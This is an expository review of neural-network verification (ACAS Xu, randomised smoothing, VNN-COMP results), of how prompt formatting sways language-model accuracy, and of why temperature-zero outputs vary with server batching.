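The proof about oncoming aircraft covers one piece of advice at one moment. It shows that the network won't advise "clear of conflict", but it would still hold if the network alternated between left and right turns that cancelled each other out. Each turn changes the distance, the angle and the previous advice, so the next decision has different inputs and may come from a different network. Katz and colleagues did not establish whether following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

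Closed-loop verification addresses this by including the aircraft's motion. The verifier starts with a set of possible positions and speeds, finds all the advice the networks could give for that set, and uses the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could be a moment later. It repeats these steps for the length of the encounter and checks whether the set ever includes a collision. This is much harder than checking one decision, because the verifier has to follow every piece of advice possible at each step, and any looseness in the bounds carries over into the next step. After many steps, the calculated set may include collisions that could never occur.

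A different approach is to find an invariant set, a group of safe states that the system can't leave in a single step. Suppose a controller has to keep a position error between −1 and 1. If each step halves the error and a gust of wind then shifts it by at most 0.4, an error that starts within the limits is at most 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 in size afterwards. That is still within the limits, so the same argument applies to every later step, no matter how many there are.

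The main annual competition for verifiers now includes problems of this kind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 12 problems in which tools had to determine whether a proposed safe region was invariant for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools solved all 12, proving invariance in six and finding counterexamples in the other six. Two tools solved all 80 problems in another set, which concerned the stability of a simulated quadrotor. These results depend on a model of the physical system, and in the quadrotor problems that model was a small neural network trained to approximate the real equations. If an aircraft responds to a command more slowly than its model does, the proof does not apply to that aircraft.

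### Certifying an image classifier by a vote

Exact verification is often too slow for large image classifiers, so some tools estimate robustness instead. CLEVER, a score introduced in 2018, measures how steeply the margin changes at random points near an image and uses the largest values to estimate the steepest slope. It then divides the margin by that slope, so a margin of 2 and an estimated slope of 4 give a score of 0.5. The score estimates a safe radius but does not guarantee it, because random samples can miss a narrow, steep region. Gradient masking can also hide the slope and make the score far too high.

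Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee for large networks by using an ordinary network to classify many noisy copies of an image and returning the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter applied it to ImageNet in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), adding independent random noise to every pixel value in each copy. The guarantee applies to this voting procedure, not to the original network on its own.

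Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy receives the most common label, and pB the probability that it receives the runner-up. No change with a total distance below R can alter the winner, where

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Total distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) is about −1.28, so R is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

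The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily. A small shift in the image has a limited effect on how likely each noisy copy is, so the share of votes for each label can't change abruptly. In the worst case, a shift of 0.3 reduces the winning label's probability in the example from 0.90 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 0.50. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about the network.

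The result also fits the earlier margin condition. If each label's score is Φ⁻¹ of its probability, the scores have a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ, which is 2 in the example. The margin is 2.56, so a change of size d can't flip the label if 2 × 2 × d is less than 2.56.

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies of the input to identify the most likely class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. Each certificate had at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds.

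An ordinary prediction needs fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the system declined to answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, that share fell to 1%. An attacker can exploit this with a change just inside the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The system then often gives no answer, which may be a problem for a component that needs one.

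More noise allows larger certified radii but also makes images harder to classify. With σ at 0.25, the smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unaltered images correctly, including 49% with a certified radius of at least 0.5. With σ at 0.5, it labelled 57% correctly, including 37% with a certified radius of at least 1. With σ at 1, it labelled 44% correctly, including only 12% with a certified radius of at least 3.

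### What verifiers could prove in 2025 and 2026

The competition has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 main benchmarks, each a set of related problems. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won it with 2,344 of 2,400 possible points, and Vibecheck came second with 2,279. Vibecheck's developers call it "vibe-coded", meaning written largely by prompting an AI model.

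The ACAS Xu problems are now almost routine. Three tools solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem, including a problem on which Reluplex ran out of time in 2017. The table shows the best result on ACAS Xu and some harder benchmarks.

| Network | Allowed change | Problems solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 300 hidden units | Ranges of distance, angle, heading and speed | 186 of 186 |
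| VGG-16 image classifier, 138 million weights | From one pixel to all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Two CIFAR-100 classifiers with 19 and 21 layers | Small changes to pixel values | 160 of 200 |
| Classifiers trained to be easy to certify | Up to 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 per value | 38 of 60 |

Every tool left more than a third of the problems in the last row unsolved, even though the networks in that row are much smaller than VGG-16, by far the largest network here. The number of weights is therefore a poor guide to difficulty. A change to one pixel leaves most ReLUs in a single case, whereas a larger change to every pixel can leave many of them uncertain. The competition's organisers had also chosen some problems in the last row because α,β-CROWN had failed to solve them in 1,000 seconds.

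These small networks also show that training for certification can reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255, the best network of one design classified 57.19% of unaltered images correctly, and the verifier certified 35.49% of all images. The best adversarially trained network reached 93.6% and 75.28%, although nobody has proved the second figure. Only 1.34% of the verification runs on the small network ran out of time, so unfinished proofs explain little of the difference. The network itself was less accurate because its training favoured weights that are easy to verify.

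Verifiers also contain errors. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. For this reason, some benchmarks contain problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. Others make such errors hard to detect. On 200 problems about small vision transformers (image classifiers built on self-attention), a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The designers had removed nearly every problem with a known counterexample, so a false claim of proof could have gone unnoticed. ACT gave ten incorrect results elsewhere, so its lead needs independent confirmation.

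Rounding creates another gap because many proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, while a computer rounds at every step. An input very close to the decision boundary can therefore get one label according to the proof and another when the network runs. The competition fixes the software version and the type of processor to make its checks repeatable, but these rules don't cover other machines. Ladner and colleagues suggest that future competitions might require tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

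### Transformers and language models

Language models are much harder to certify, partly because of self-attention. For each token, self-attention averages values from all the tokens, giving more weight to those that match it better. In *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved that the standard form, which measures the match by multiplying the tokens' numbers together, has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs.

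A small example shows why. Represent three tokens by the numbers t, a and −a, and let the match between two tokens be the product of their numbers. The output for the first token is the average of t, a and −a, with weights proportional to e^(t × t), e^(t × a) and e^(−t × a). When t is 0, all three weights are equal and the output is 0. Near that point, the output rises with a slope of

(1 + 2a²) / 3

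The slope is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, where changing t by 0.001 moves the output by about 6.7. With a large enough a, the slope exceeds any constant. Increasing a makes the weights respond more strongly to t and moves the values being averaged further apart. These two effects multiply, so the slope grows in proportion to a². *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) likewise describes the cause as a variance with no upper limit.

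Kim and colleagues proposed a version that measures the match by the distance between tokens. In the example, the tokens at a and −a would receive almost no weight when far from t, so they couldn't dominate the output. This version has a finite Lipschitz constant, and the researchers used it in a language model that works on single characters.

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) argues that the lack of a global Lipschitz constant matters little in practice, because the possible inputs are finite in number and therefore bounded. But the resulting constant can still be too large to prove that a small change cannot alter the output. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the known bounds on the constant grow with both the size of the inputs and the length of the text.

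*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues against global Lipschitz constraints on language models. These constraints measure distances between lists of numbers instead of differences between texts, and their bounds become looser with every layer. They also prevent a model from putting nearly all its attention on one token, which it may need to do to follow an exact procedure. This argument is theoretical, and the results from the small character model don't show whether it holds for large systems.

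Checking every prompt is also infeasible. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. A verifier that can only submit prompts and read the answers may have to try all of them, so a practical proof has to cover a set with a simpler description, such as all sentences that fit a certain pattern.

The competition's text benchmark is much more modest. A language model converts a sentence and its automatically generated rewordings into points in a 30-dimensional space. The verifier then checks whether a small classifier, with 128 hidden units, gives the same label to every point in the smallest box around them. One of the two classifiers recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. A counterexample may be a point that matches no actual sentence. A proof may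 not cover rewordings that weren't generated, because they may lie outside the box. The proofs also don't cover the model that converts the sentences. Such a proof could support a filter placed in front of a chatbot, but it doesn't cover the chatbot's answers.

### Do certificates cover the changes that matter?

The main objection to certificates for image classifiers is that they cover changes cameras don't produce. In the smoothing example, the certified radius was 0.64. Brightening a 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph by one step out of 255 adds 1/255 to each of its 150,528 values, for a total distance of about 1.52. This change is too small to see, yet it is more than twice the certified radius. Moving the camera slightly, or pointing it through rain, usually changes the pixel values by far more.

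A verifier can also work with other sets of changes. A competition benchmark called MetaRoom describes how an indoor scene changes as a camera moves or turns, and three tools solved 99 of its 100 problems. But the movements were only around a hundredth of a millimetre, and the rotations a few ten-thousandths of a degree. Another benchmark uses a neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits and tests whether a classifier labels all of them correctly. Six tools solved all 72 problems, 64 of them with proofs. These proofs cover a recognisable kind of distortion, but only the versions that the generating network produces, and real handwriting could slant in other ways.

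The objection is weaker for ACAS Xu. Its inputs are physical quantities, and the property about oncoming aircraft covers every combination of them within stated ranges, rather than a small region around one recorded example. An engineer can judge directly whether those ranges include the encounters that matter, whereas no short list of ranges can describe all photographs of a pedestrian.

A certificate also guarantees that an attacker who can alter pixel values only within the certified radius can't change the label, even with a method invented later. Adversarial training offers no such guarantee. But the certificate doesn't cover changes outside the radius, and a sticker on a road sign can exceed it by changing a few pixels by a large amount. A radius of 0.64, for example, allows a single pixel value to change by at most 163 of the 255 steps, and only if no other value changes.

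## A language model whose accuracy depends on prompt formatting

A prompt, the text that a language model receives, often contains a few solved examples before the question, so that the model can follow their form. A separator, usually a line break, divides one example from the next. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only this separator, trying 30 characters, including the line break, the comma and the hash sign.

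They tested four open models, whose weights anyone can download, and OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o. The main test was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics. The table gives each model's best and worst accuracy on MMLU and the spread, which is the difference between them in percentage points. The last two columns give the spread on ARC-Challenge (science questions) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge).

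| Model | Best separator on MMLU | Worst separator on MMLU | Spread, MMLU | Spread, ARC-Challenge | Spread, CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52% (line break) | 34% (ampersand) | 18 | 6 | 29 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60% (exclamation mark) | 31% (question mark) | 29 | 10 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65% (exclamation mark) | 40% (dollar sign) | 25 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80% (exclamation mark) | 64% (closing bracket) | 16 | 3 | 40 |
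| GPT-4o | 79% (at sign) | 33% (question mark) | 46 | not tested | not tested |

The effect depended heavily on the test. Qwen's accuracy moved by 25 points on MMLU and by less than 2 on ARC-Challenge. The larger Llama model was not consistently less sensitive, since the 70-billion-weight version had a smaller spread than the 8-billion one on two tests and a larger one on the third. A spread measures only the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so a single separator can account for most of it. On CommonsenseQA, Gemma scored between 79% and 82% with 29 of the separators, but 65% with the question mark.

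The separator also affected which model came first. In Su and colleagues' full MMLU results, when the three smaller models all get the same separator, Qwen leads with 25 of the 30 characters, Gemma with five and Llama with none. The paper says that changing the separator can put any model in the lead, but Llama comes first only if the models get different separators, for example a line break for Llama (52%) and hash signs for Gemma (49%) and Qwen (42%). This matters for published scores because two developers may well have tested their models with different formats.

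### FormatSpread and the 76-point gap

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, had already found larger gaps. They wrote a set of rules that generates equivalent formats for a task. If a prompt labels its parts "Passage:" and "Answer:", the rules can put the labels in capitals, replace the colon with a dash, or move the second label to a new line. They can also number answer options with Roman numerals instead of letters. The labels, instructions and questions keep their wording, so the correct answers stay the same.

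Across 53 tasks, each tested with ten randomly chosen formats, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The median is a better guide to an ordinary task, but it is probably too low because a sample of ten will often miss the best and worst possible formats. Larger models, more solved examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect.

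Testing every format on every question would be expensive, so FormatSpread, the search program that Sclar and colleagues built, tries formats on small batches of questions and tests the promising ones on more. It uses half of its tests to look for the best format and half to look for the worst. It needs only the model's answers, so it also works on commercial models. It searched 320 formats on GPT-3.5 at an average cost of under 10 dollars per task and found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

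Comparing models in one fixed format can still be unfair, because a format that suits one model may not suit another. In a comparison of LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, when one model won by at least 2 points in one format, the other won by at least 2 points in another format about 14% of the time.

### How prompts with the same meaning drift apart

Liu and Chu looked for the cause inside the model. They compared hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let h₀ and h₁ be the hidden states that two prompts with the same meaning produce at some layer, and let p(y | h) be the probability that the model then gives to a token y, such as the letter of the correct answer. If h₀ and h₁ are close together, the slope at h₀ gives a good estimate of the difference in log probability:

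log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀) ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

Here g is the gradient of log p with respect to the hidden state. This estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, meaning that it treats the function as a straight line near h₀. The product on the right is largest when the change points in the same direction as the gradient, so to the same approximation

|log p(y | h₁) − log p(y | h₀)| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖h₁ − h₀‖

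For example, if the gradient has length 0.05 and the distance is 20, the limit is 1, so the token's probability can change by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. The formula resembles the Lipschitz bound but uses the slope at one point instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion weights, using 12 differently worded templates. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between hidden states grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank too little to offset this growth, so the bound rose from layer to layer. An image classifier they studied for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. Typing errors usually drove the hidden states further apart than stray spaces or capitals did, and paraphrases had the smallest effect. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization,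 since a misspelled word often breaks into different tokens while a paraphrase leaves most tokens intact.

They then tested whether the distance causes the difference in output. They ran the model on one prompt, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the one from the other prompt, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average difference in log probability was 2.49 without this step, or a factor of about 12 in probability. Replacing the state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, halfway through to 1.06, and three quarters of the way through to 0.73, a factor of about 2. The other ten models showed the same pattern.

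The test supports the claim that the difference travels through the hidden states. It is weaker evidence about why the distance grows, because copying one prompt's state into the other is almost guaranteed to make the outputs more alike. The distances are also not directly comparable with those from the image classifier. Liu and Chu scaled the classifier's lists of numbers to length 1 before measuring, so no two could be more than 2 apart, and a distance of 70 is possible only without that scaling. Some of the growth may occur because the numbers get larger in later layers.

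A straight-line estimate is also reliable only over short distances, and a distance of 70 may be too long. The bound covers only one token, and the change in probability may be smaller than the margin. The models tested had at most 4 billion weights, so the results may not apply to much larger ones.

In one of Su and colleagues' tasks, the prompt lists pairs of words and the model has to find the partner of a given word. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0 to 95% depending on the separator. A measure of the model's attention to the correct entry was 25% higher with a line break than with a space, which suggests that some separators make it harder for the model to find the right place in the prompt.

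### Why an average hides the problem

Suppose a model answers the same ten questions with two different prompts. It gets questions 1 and 2 wrong with prompt A, and questions 9 and 10 wrong with prompt B. Its accuracy is 80% with both, so the spread is zero, but four of the ten answers change between right and wrong. Someone who asks question 1 gets a correct answer only with prompt B.

Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes this visible. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Over all 20 answers the mean is 0.8 and the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The average for each question is 1 for six questions and 0.5 for the other four, and the variance of these averages is

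(6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.3²) / 10 = 0.06

The remaining 0.10 comes from differences between prompts on the same question. The choice of prompt therefore accounts for 62.5% of the variance, even though neither prompt is better overall. Statisticians call this an interaction because the effect of the prompt depends on the question.

In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) measured this interaction in four models and found that it accounted for an average of 54% of the variability in results on individual examples. The share exceeded 70% on two tasks, which tested whether a statement follows from a text and whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst for every example. Searching for the best prompt can therefore improve the average result but still leave many users with a phrasing that fails on their question.

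PromptSensiScore, which Liu and Chu also used, detects such changes. For each question, it finds the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, then averages these shares over all questions. The example has one pair per question, and the answers differ in correctness on four of the ten questions, so the score is 0.4. If 12 prompts produce nine right answers and three wrong ones to a question, 27 of the 66 pairs differ in correctness, and that question scores 0.41. The measure misses a change from one wrong answer to another.

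### How much comes from rigid scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. One common method compares the probabilities that the model gives to a few fixed strings, such as "A" and "B", as the next piece of text, instead of scoring a written answer. If the model was about to write "The correct answer is B", all the letters have low probabilities at that point, and tiny differences between them decide the score. Another method searches the output for an expected pattern and marks a correct answer wrong if the model words it differently.

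Hua and colleagues compared such rigid scoring methods with a second language model that judged whether each answer matched the correct one. They used seven models, six benchmarks and 12 templates. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of accuracy across templates was 28 points with rigid scoring and 0.5 with the judge. The judge also made the rankings of four open models more stable. Their average correlation between templates, where 1 means an identical order, rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions produced rankings as stable as the judge's.

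The objection applies to the separator experiment. Su and colleagues scored the open models by their answer probabilities, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise. They could not do this for GPT-4o, so they used a program to extract its written answers, and wrote another when the first failed to read them properly. GPT-4o then scored 33% with the question mark, 49% with the colon and between 61% and 79% with every other separator. The two isolated drops could partly reflect answers that the new program also failed to recognise.

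But the data from Hua and colleagues also contain evidence of real sensitivity. They asked people to judge the answers to 300 questions, each under all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, which Hua and colleagues take as a sign that the templates matter little. For the other 27%, the answers were right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA, this happened for 48% of the questions. Rigid scoring cannot explain these changes, because people judged the answers. Average accuracy can stay almost constant despite such changes, as in the example with ten questions.

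Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, removed the scoring problem in another way. They asked ten open models questions such as which of two rivers is longer, put each pair in both orders, and discarded every reply that did not name a valid answer. The order still affected the results in all ten models. The smallest Qwen model was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct river was in the position it favoured. The models often chose wrongly even when their own estimates of the two lengths would have given the right answer.

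*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, June 2026) includes a case that produced both a scoring failure and a real error. The prompt described a 72-year-old smoker with a cough and breathlessness and asked for a diagnosis under the label "answer". When the prompt used different vocabulary, the model still correctly diagnosed chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, but it used the label "My answer is", so a program that accepts only the requested label would miss the diagnosis. When the prompt used a different sentence structure, the model incorrectly diagnosed fluid in the lungs.

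Alkaeed concludes that models handle replaced words better than rearranged sentences. The study is weak evidence about current systems because it tested older ones such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Its rewording method also sometimes changed the meaning, as when it replaced "auscultation" (listening to sounds inside the body) with "stethoscope".

Rigid scoring therefore probably explains much of the largest gaps in average accuracy. It does not explain why individual answers change with prompt formatting even when people check the answers or a study discards unreadable replies.

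### Newer commercial models

In *Brittlebench*, the broadest recent test, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the correct answers. The models tested included two commercial ones, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. In a check of samples from every combination of benchmark and alteration, 99.8% of the altered questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

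The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost compared with the unaltered prompt. Each figure is the loss from the most damaging alteration of its kind, averaged over the benchmarks. "Padding" means extra characters, such as spaces or quotation marks, at the start and end of the prompt. "Added context" means material such as an emotional phrase or a role for the model to play.

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
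|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Padding, which is close to what Sclar and Su studied, hardly affected the two commercial models but lowered the small Llama's score by over 20 points. Typing errors lowered the score of every model in the table by 6 to 10 points. Paraphrases lowered most models' scores only slightly, which fits the results of Hua and colleagues, who tested reworded templates but not misspelled questions. The studies may therefore seem to conflict partly because they tested different kinds of changes. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the losses from paraphrases may also have been small because the language model that wrote them put the questions into more standard English.

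A single alteration changed the order of the models in 63% of cases. For some models, the alterations accounted for up to half of the total variance in correctness, calculated as in the ten-question example. This share is an upper limit because each prompt ran only once, and some answers might have changed if the same prompt had run again. GPT-5 ran at its minimum reasoning setting, so its losses may be smaller in normal use.

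Both commercial models date from 2025, and there is little evidence on later ones. *Think Fast* (2026) tested how well models answer when told not to write out their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, often ignored that instruction on some benchmarks, so the researchers forced its replies into a fixed structure. Its score fell on the ARC-AGI-1 visual puzzles and rose slightly on two other tests. So the format of a reply can still matter, but the fixed structure also stopped the model from reasoning at length, which alone could explain the fall.

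### Changing the prompt or the answer

The cheapest response is to report a range of scores instead of one. A FormatSpread search costs under 10 dollars per task, which most developers can afford. Yet *POSIX* (2024), which proposes another measure of prompt sensitivity, notes that the documents published with popular models often omit such analysis. Reporting a range alerts users to the problem but does not change the model. The range can also be narrow even when many individual answers change with the format.

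Su and colleagues added one line to the prompt that names the separator. This raised the average accuracy of every model they tested with it, but their full results show that it reduced the spread in accuracy less reliably.

| Model and test | Average accuracy without the line | With the line | Spread without the line | With the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 39.8% | 42.7% | 18.3 | 17.5 |
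| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | 73.7% | 76.5% | 16.1 | 16.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 49.7% | 63.9% | 25.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 29.9% | 57.8% | 29.1 | 46.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, CommonsenseQA | 52.2% | 77.8% | 40.0 | 17.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CommonsenseQA | 81.7% | 83.1% | 5.1 | 2.1 |

The small Llama's average accuracy on CommonsenseQA almost doubled, but its spread widened because accuracy rose far more with some separators than with others. Asking the model to pick a good prompt doesn't solve the problem either. According to *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2025), models can write variations of a prompt but cannot predict which will work best.

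Calibration corrects a model's general preference for certain answers. In the version Sadrieh describes, the user first submits the prompt with a meaningless entry such as "N/A" in place of the question. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. If a real question produces 0.6 and 0.4, dividing these by the first pair gives 0.86 for "yes" and 1.33 for "no", so the corrected answer is "no". Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which small prompt changes shifted performance by up to 30% and calibration removed part of the effect.

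This method requires at least one extra query for every new prompt format and access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. Because it applies the same correction to every question, it can do little to correct for phrasings that help with one question and hurt with another.

Voting over paraphrases deals with the interaction more directly. The user asks the same question in several ways and takes the most common answer. If the earlier example included a prompt C that failed only on questions 5 and 6, at least two of the three prompts would be right on every question. The vote would then be 100% accurate, compared with 80% for each prompt alone. If all three prompts failed on the same two questions, the vote would still be 80% accurate. Sadrieh's finding that the best phrasing varies from example to example suggests that errors often fall on different questions,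 as voting requires.

Combining answers from three prompts takes three times as much computation as using one, and it works best when the answers are short enough to compare. Sadrieh cites Ask Me Anything, in which combining imperfect prompts outperformed a single hand-tuned prompt. A related method, self-consistency, samples several chains of reasoning for one fixed prompt and combines their answers. This reduces the effect of random variation between samples, but an error caused by the prompt's phrasing can appear in all of them.

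Letting a model write out its reasoning may also help. Lehmann and colleagues found that this made models of all sizes use their own estimates more consistently when comparing rivers or cities. However, the model then produces more text for every answer, which takes time and money.

### Changing the training

Another approach is to train the model on many phrasings of each instruction. Sadrieh compared several versions, and adding paraphrases to the training data improved average accuracy the most, but it did not reliably reduce the variation on individual examples. Two other methods penalise the model during training when paraphrases lead to different output probabilities or hidden states, but their gains did not carry over from the training data to the test data.

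Su and colleagues used randomly chosen separators when fine-tuning (further training) a small Llama model and saw no consistent improvement. They suspect that the training data was unsuitable because it contained no prompts with solved examples. Their experiment could not have shown much improvement on MMLU in any case, because the model's spread was only about 1 point after ordinary fine-tuning. It was about 2 points after training with random separators.

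Sadrieh attributes the weakness of paraphrase training to conflicting gradients. Each phrasing produces its own gradient during training, and for 57% of the weights, the gradients from at least two phrasings had opposite signs. Ordinary training averages the gradients, which cancelled about a fifth of their total size.

The remedy is to merge the gradients differently. Suppose the gradients from three phrasings would change one weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1. The ordinary average is +0.2. Prompt-TIES discards very small values, finds which direction has more support, and averages only the values in that direction, which here gives +0.35. Prompt-DARE drops values at random instead of by size and enlarges the rest to compensate. When training adjusted all of a model's weights, these methods nearly halved the variance on individual examples, with little loss of accuracy.

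This is the largest reduction in per-example variation among the training methods that Sadrieh compared, but the result comes from one thesis and four models. Keeping the gradients of different phrasings separate before merging them adds work to training. Only someone who can retrain the model can use this method, so customers of a commercial service have to rely on others, such as voting.

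## One prompt, several answers at temperature zero

The same prompt often produces different texts even with greedy decoding, which should give the same output every time. The AI company Thinking Machines tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025). Its researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open model, at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. They received 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

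All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, which included the date of Feynman's birth. At the next token, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight can account for at most eight of the 80 distinct texts, so the answers that named Queens must have split later into at least 72. The first difference was harmless because Queens is part of New York City, but in a mathematical proof or a computer program, a different token can lead to a wrong result.

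### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest. Language models commonly use BF16, FP16 or FP32. FP32 takes up 32 bits. The other two take up 16 bits each, but BF16 uses more of them to cover a wider range of sizes and fewer for precision.

| Format | Bits for precision | Next number it can store after 1 |
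|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 7 | about 1.0078 |
| FP16 | 10 | about 1.00098 |
| FP32 | 23 | about 1.00000012 |

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 1.0, 0.0016 and 0.0027 in BF16. Adding 0.0016 to 1.0 gives 1.0016, which rounds back to 1.0, and the same happens with 0.0027, so the total is 1.0. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1.0 and the next BF16 number, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. The exact answer is 1.0043. In FP32, both orders give the same result for these numbers, but for other numbers the results can differ in the last digit.

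### From server load to a different token

According to a common explanation, the order of additions varies because a graphics processor (GPU) has many cores working at once. If each core added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order would depend on which core finished first. Willison (2025), a software blogger, believed this, "like many others", until he read the Thinking Machines post.

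Concurrency alone is a poor explanation for different answers at temperature zero, because the programs that run language models rarely add numbers in order of arrival. Either one core computes a whole sum, or several cores compute parts of it and the program combines the parts in a fixed order. When Thinking Machines multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. A server that receives exactly the same set of requests also produces the same outputs each time, even though its cores work in parallel.

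The set of requests on the server varies from one run to the next. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch because this is faster, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The kernels that do the arithmetic use different methods for different batch sizes. A large batch has enough work for each core to compute whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds the parts. In the BF16 example, one core might add all three numbers from left to right and get 1.0, while two cores might handle 1.0 and the pair of small numbers separately and get 1.0078. Other users' requests can therefore change the rounding in a user's answer, even though their text is not part of the input for that answer.

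A kernel is batch-invariant if its result for one request doesn't depend on how many others share the batch. Standard kernels for multiplying tables of numbers usually aren't. Thinking Machines multiplied one row of numbers by a table, first alone and then in a batch of 2,048 rows, and the results for that row differed by up to 1,669. That difference was tiny in proportion, since each result was a sum of 4,096 products, many of them in the hundreds of thousands. It was the same on every repeat because each calculation was deterministic for a given batch size.

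These differences pass through the model's layers and slightly change the scores of the possible next tokens. Usually the same token still has the highest score. Yuan and colleagues show an exception, in which the most likely token differed between two BF16 runs on the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

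In BF16, a lead of almost six percentage points can be a near tie. A token's probability is proportional to e raised to the power of its score, so a ratio of 49.75 to 43.91 means the scores differed by about 0.125. That is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the scores lay in that range, the score of "know" only had to fall by one rounding step to produce the second set of probabilities. Steps this coarse also make exact ties likely, which fits the many exact ties Du and colleagues found where their BF16 and FP16 outputs diverged.

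Once the tokens differ, the two runs continue different texts, and later differences no longer depend on rounding. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests on a small Llama model one at a time, then again in batches of varying size. In the 80 requests they plotted, the first few hundred tokens typically matched, and some answers matched for all 512 tokens. But after the first mismatch, most answers diverged again almost immediately.

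Longer answers are more likely to contain a flip because every token is another chance for one. If rounding flipped one token in 10,000, a 500-token answer would have about a 5% chance of containing at least one flip, while a 30,000-token chain of reasoning would have about a 95% chance.

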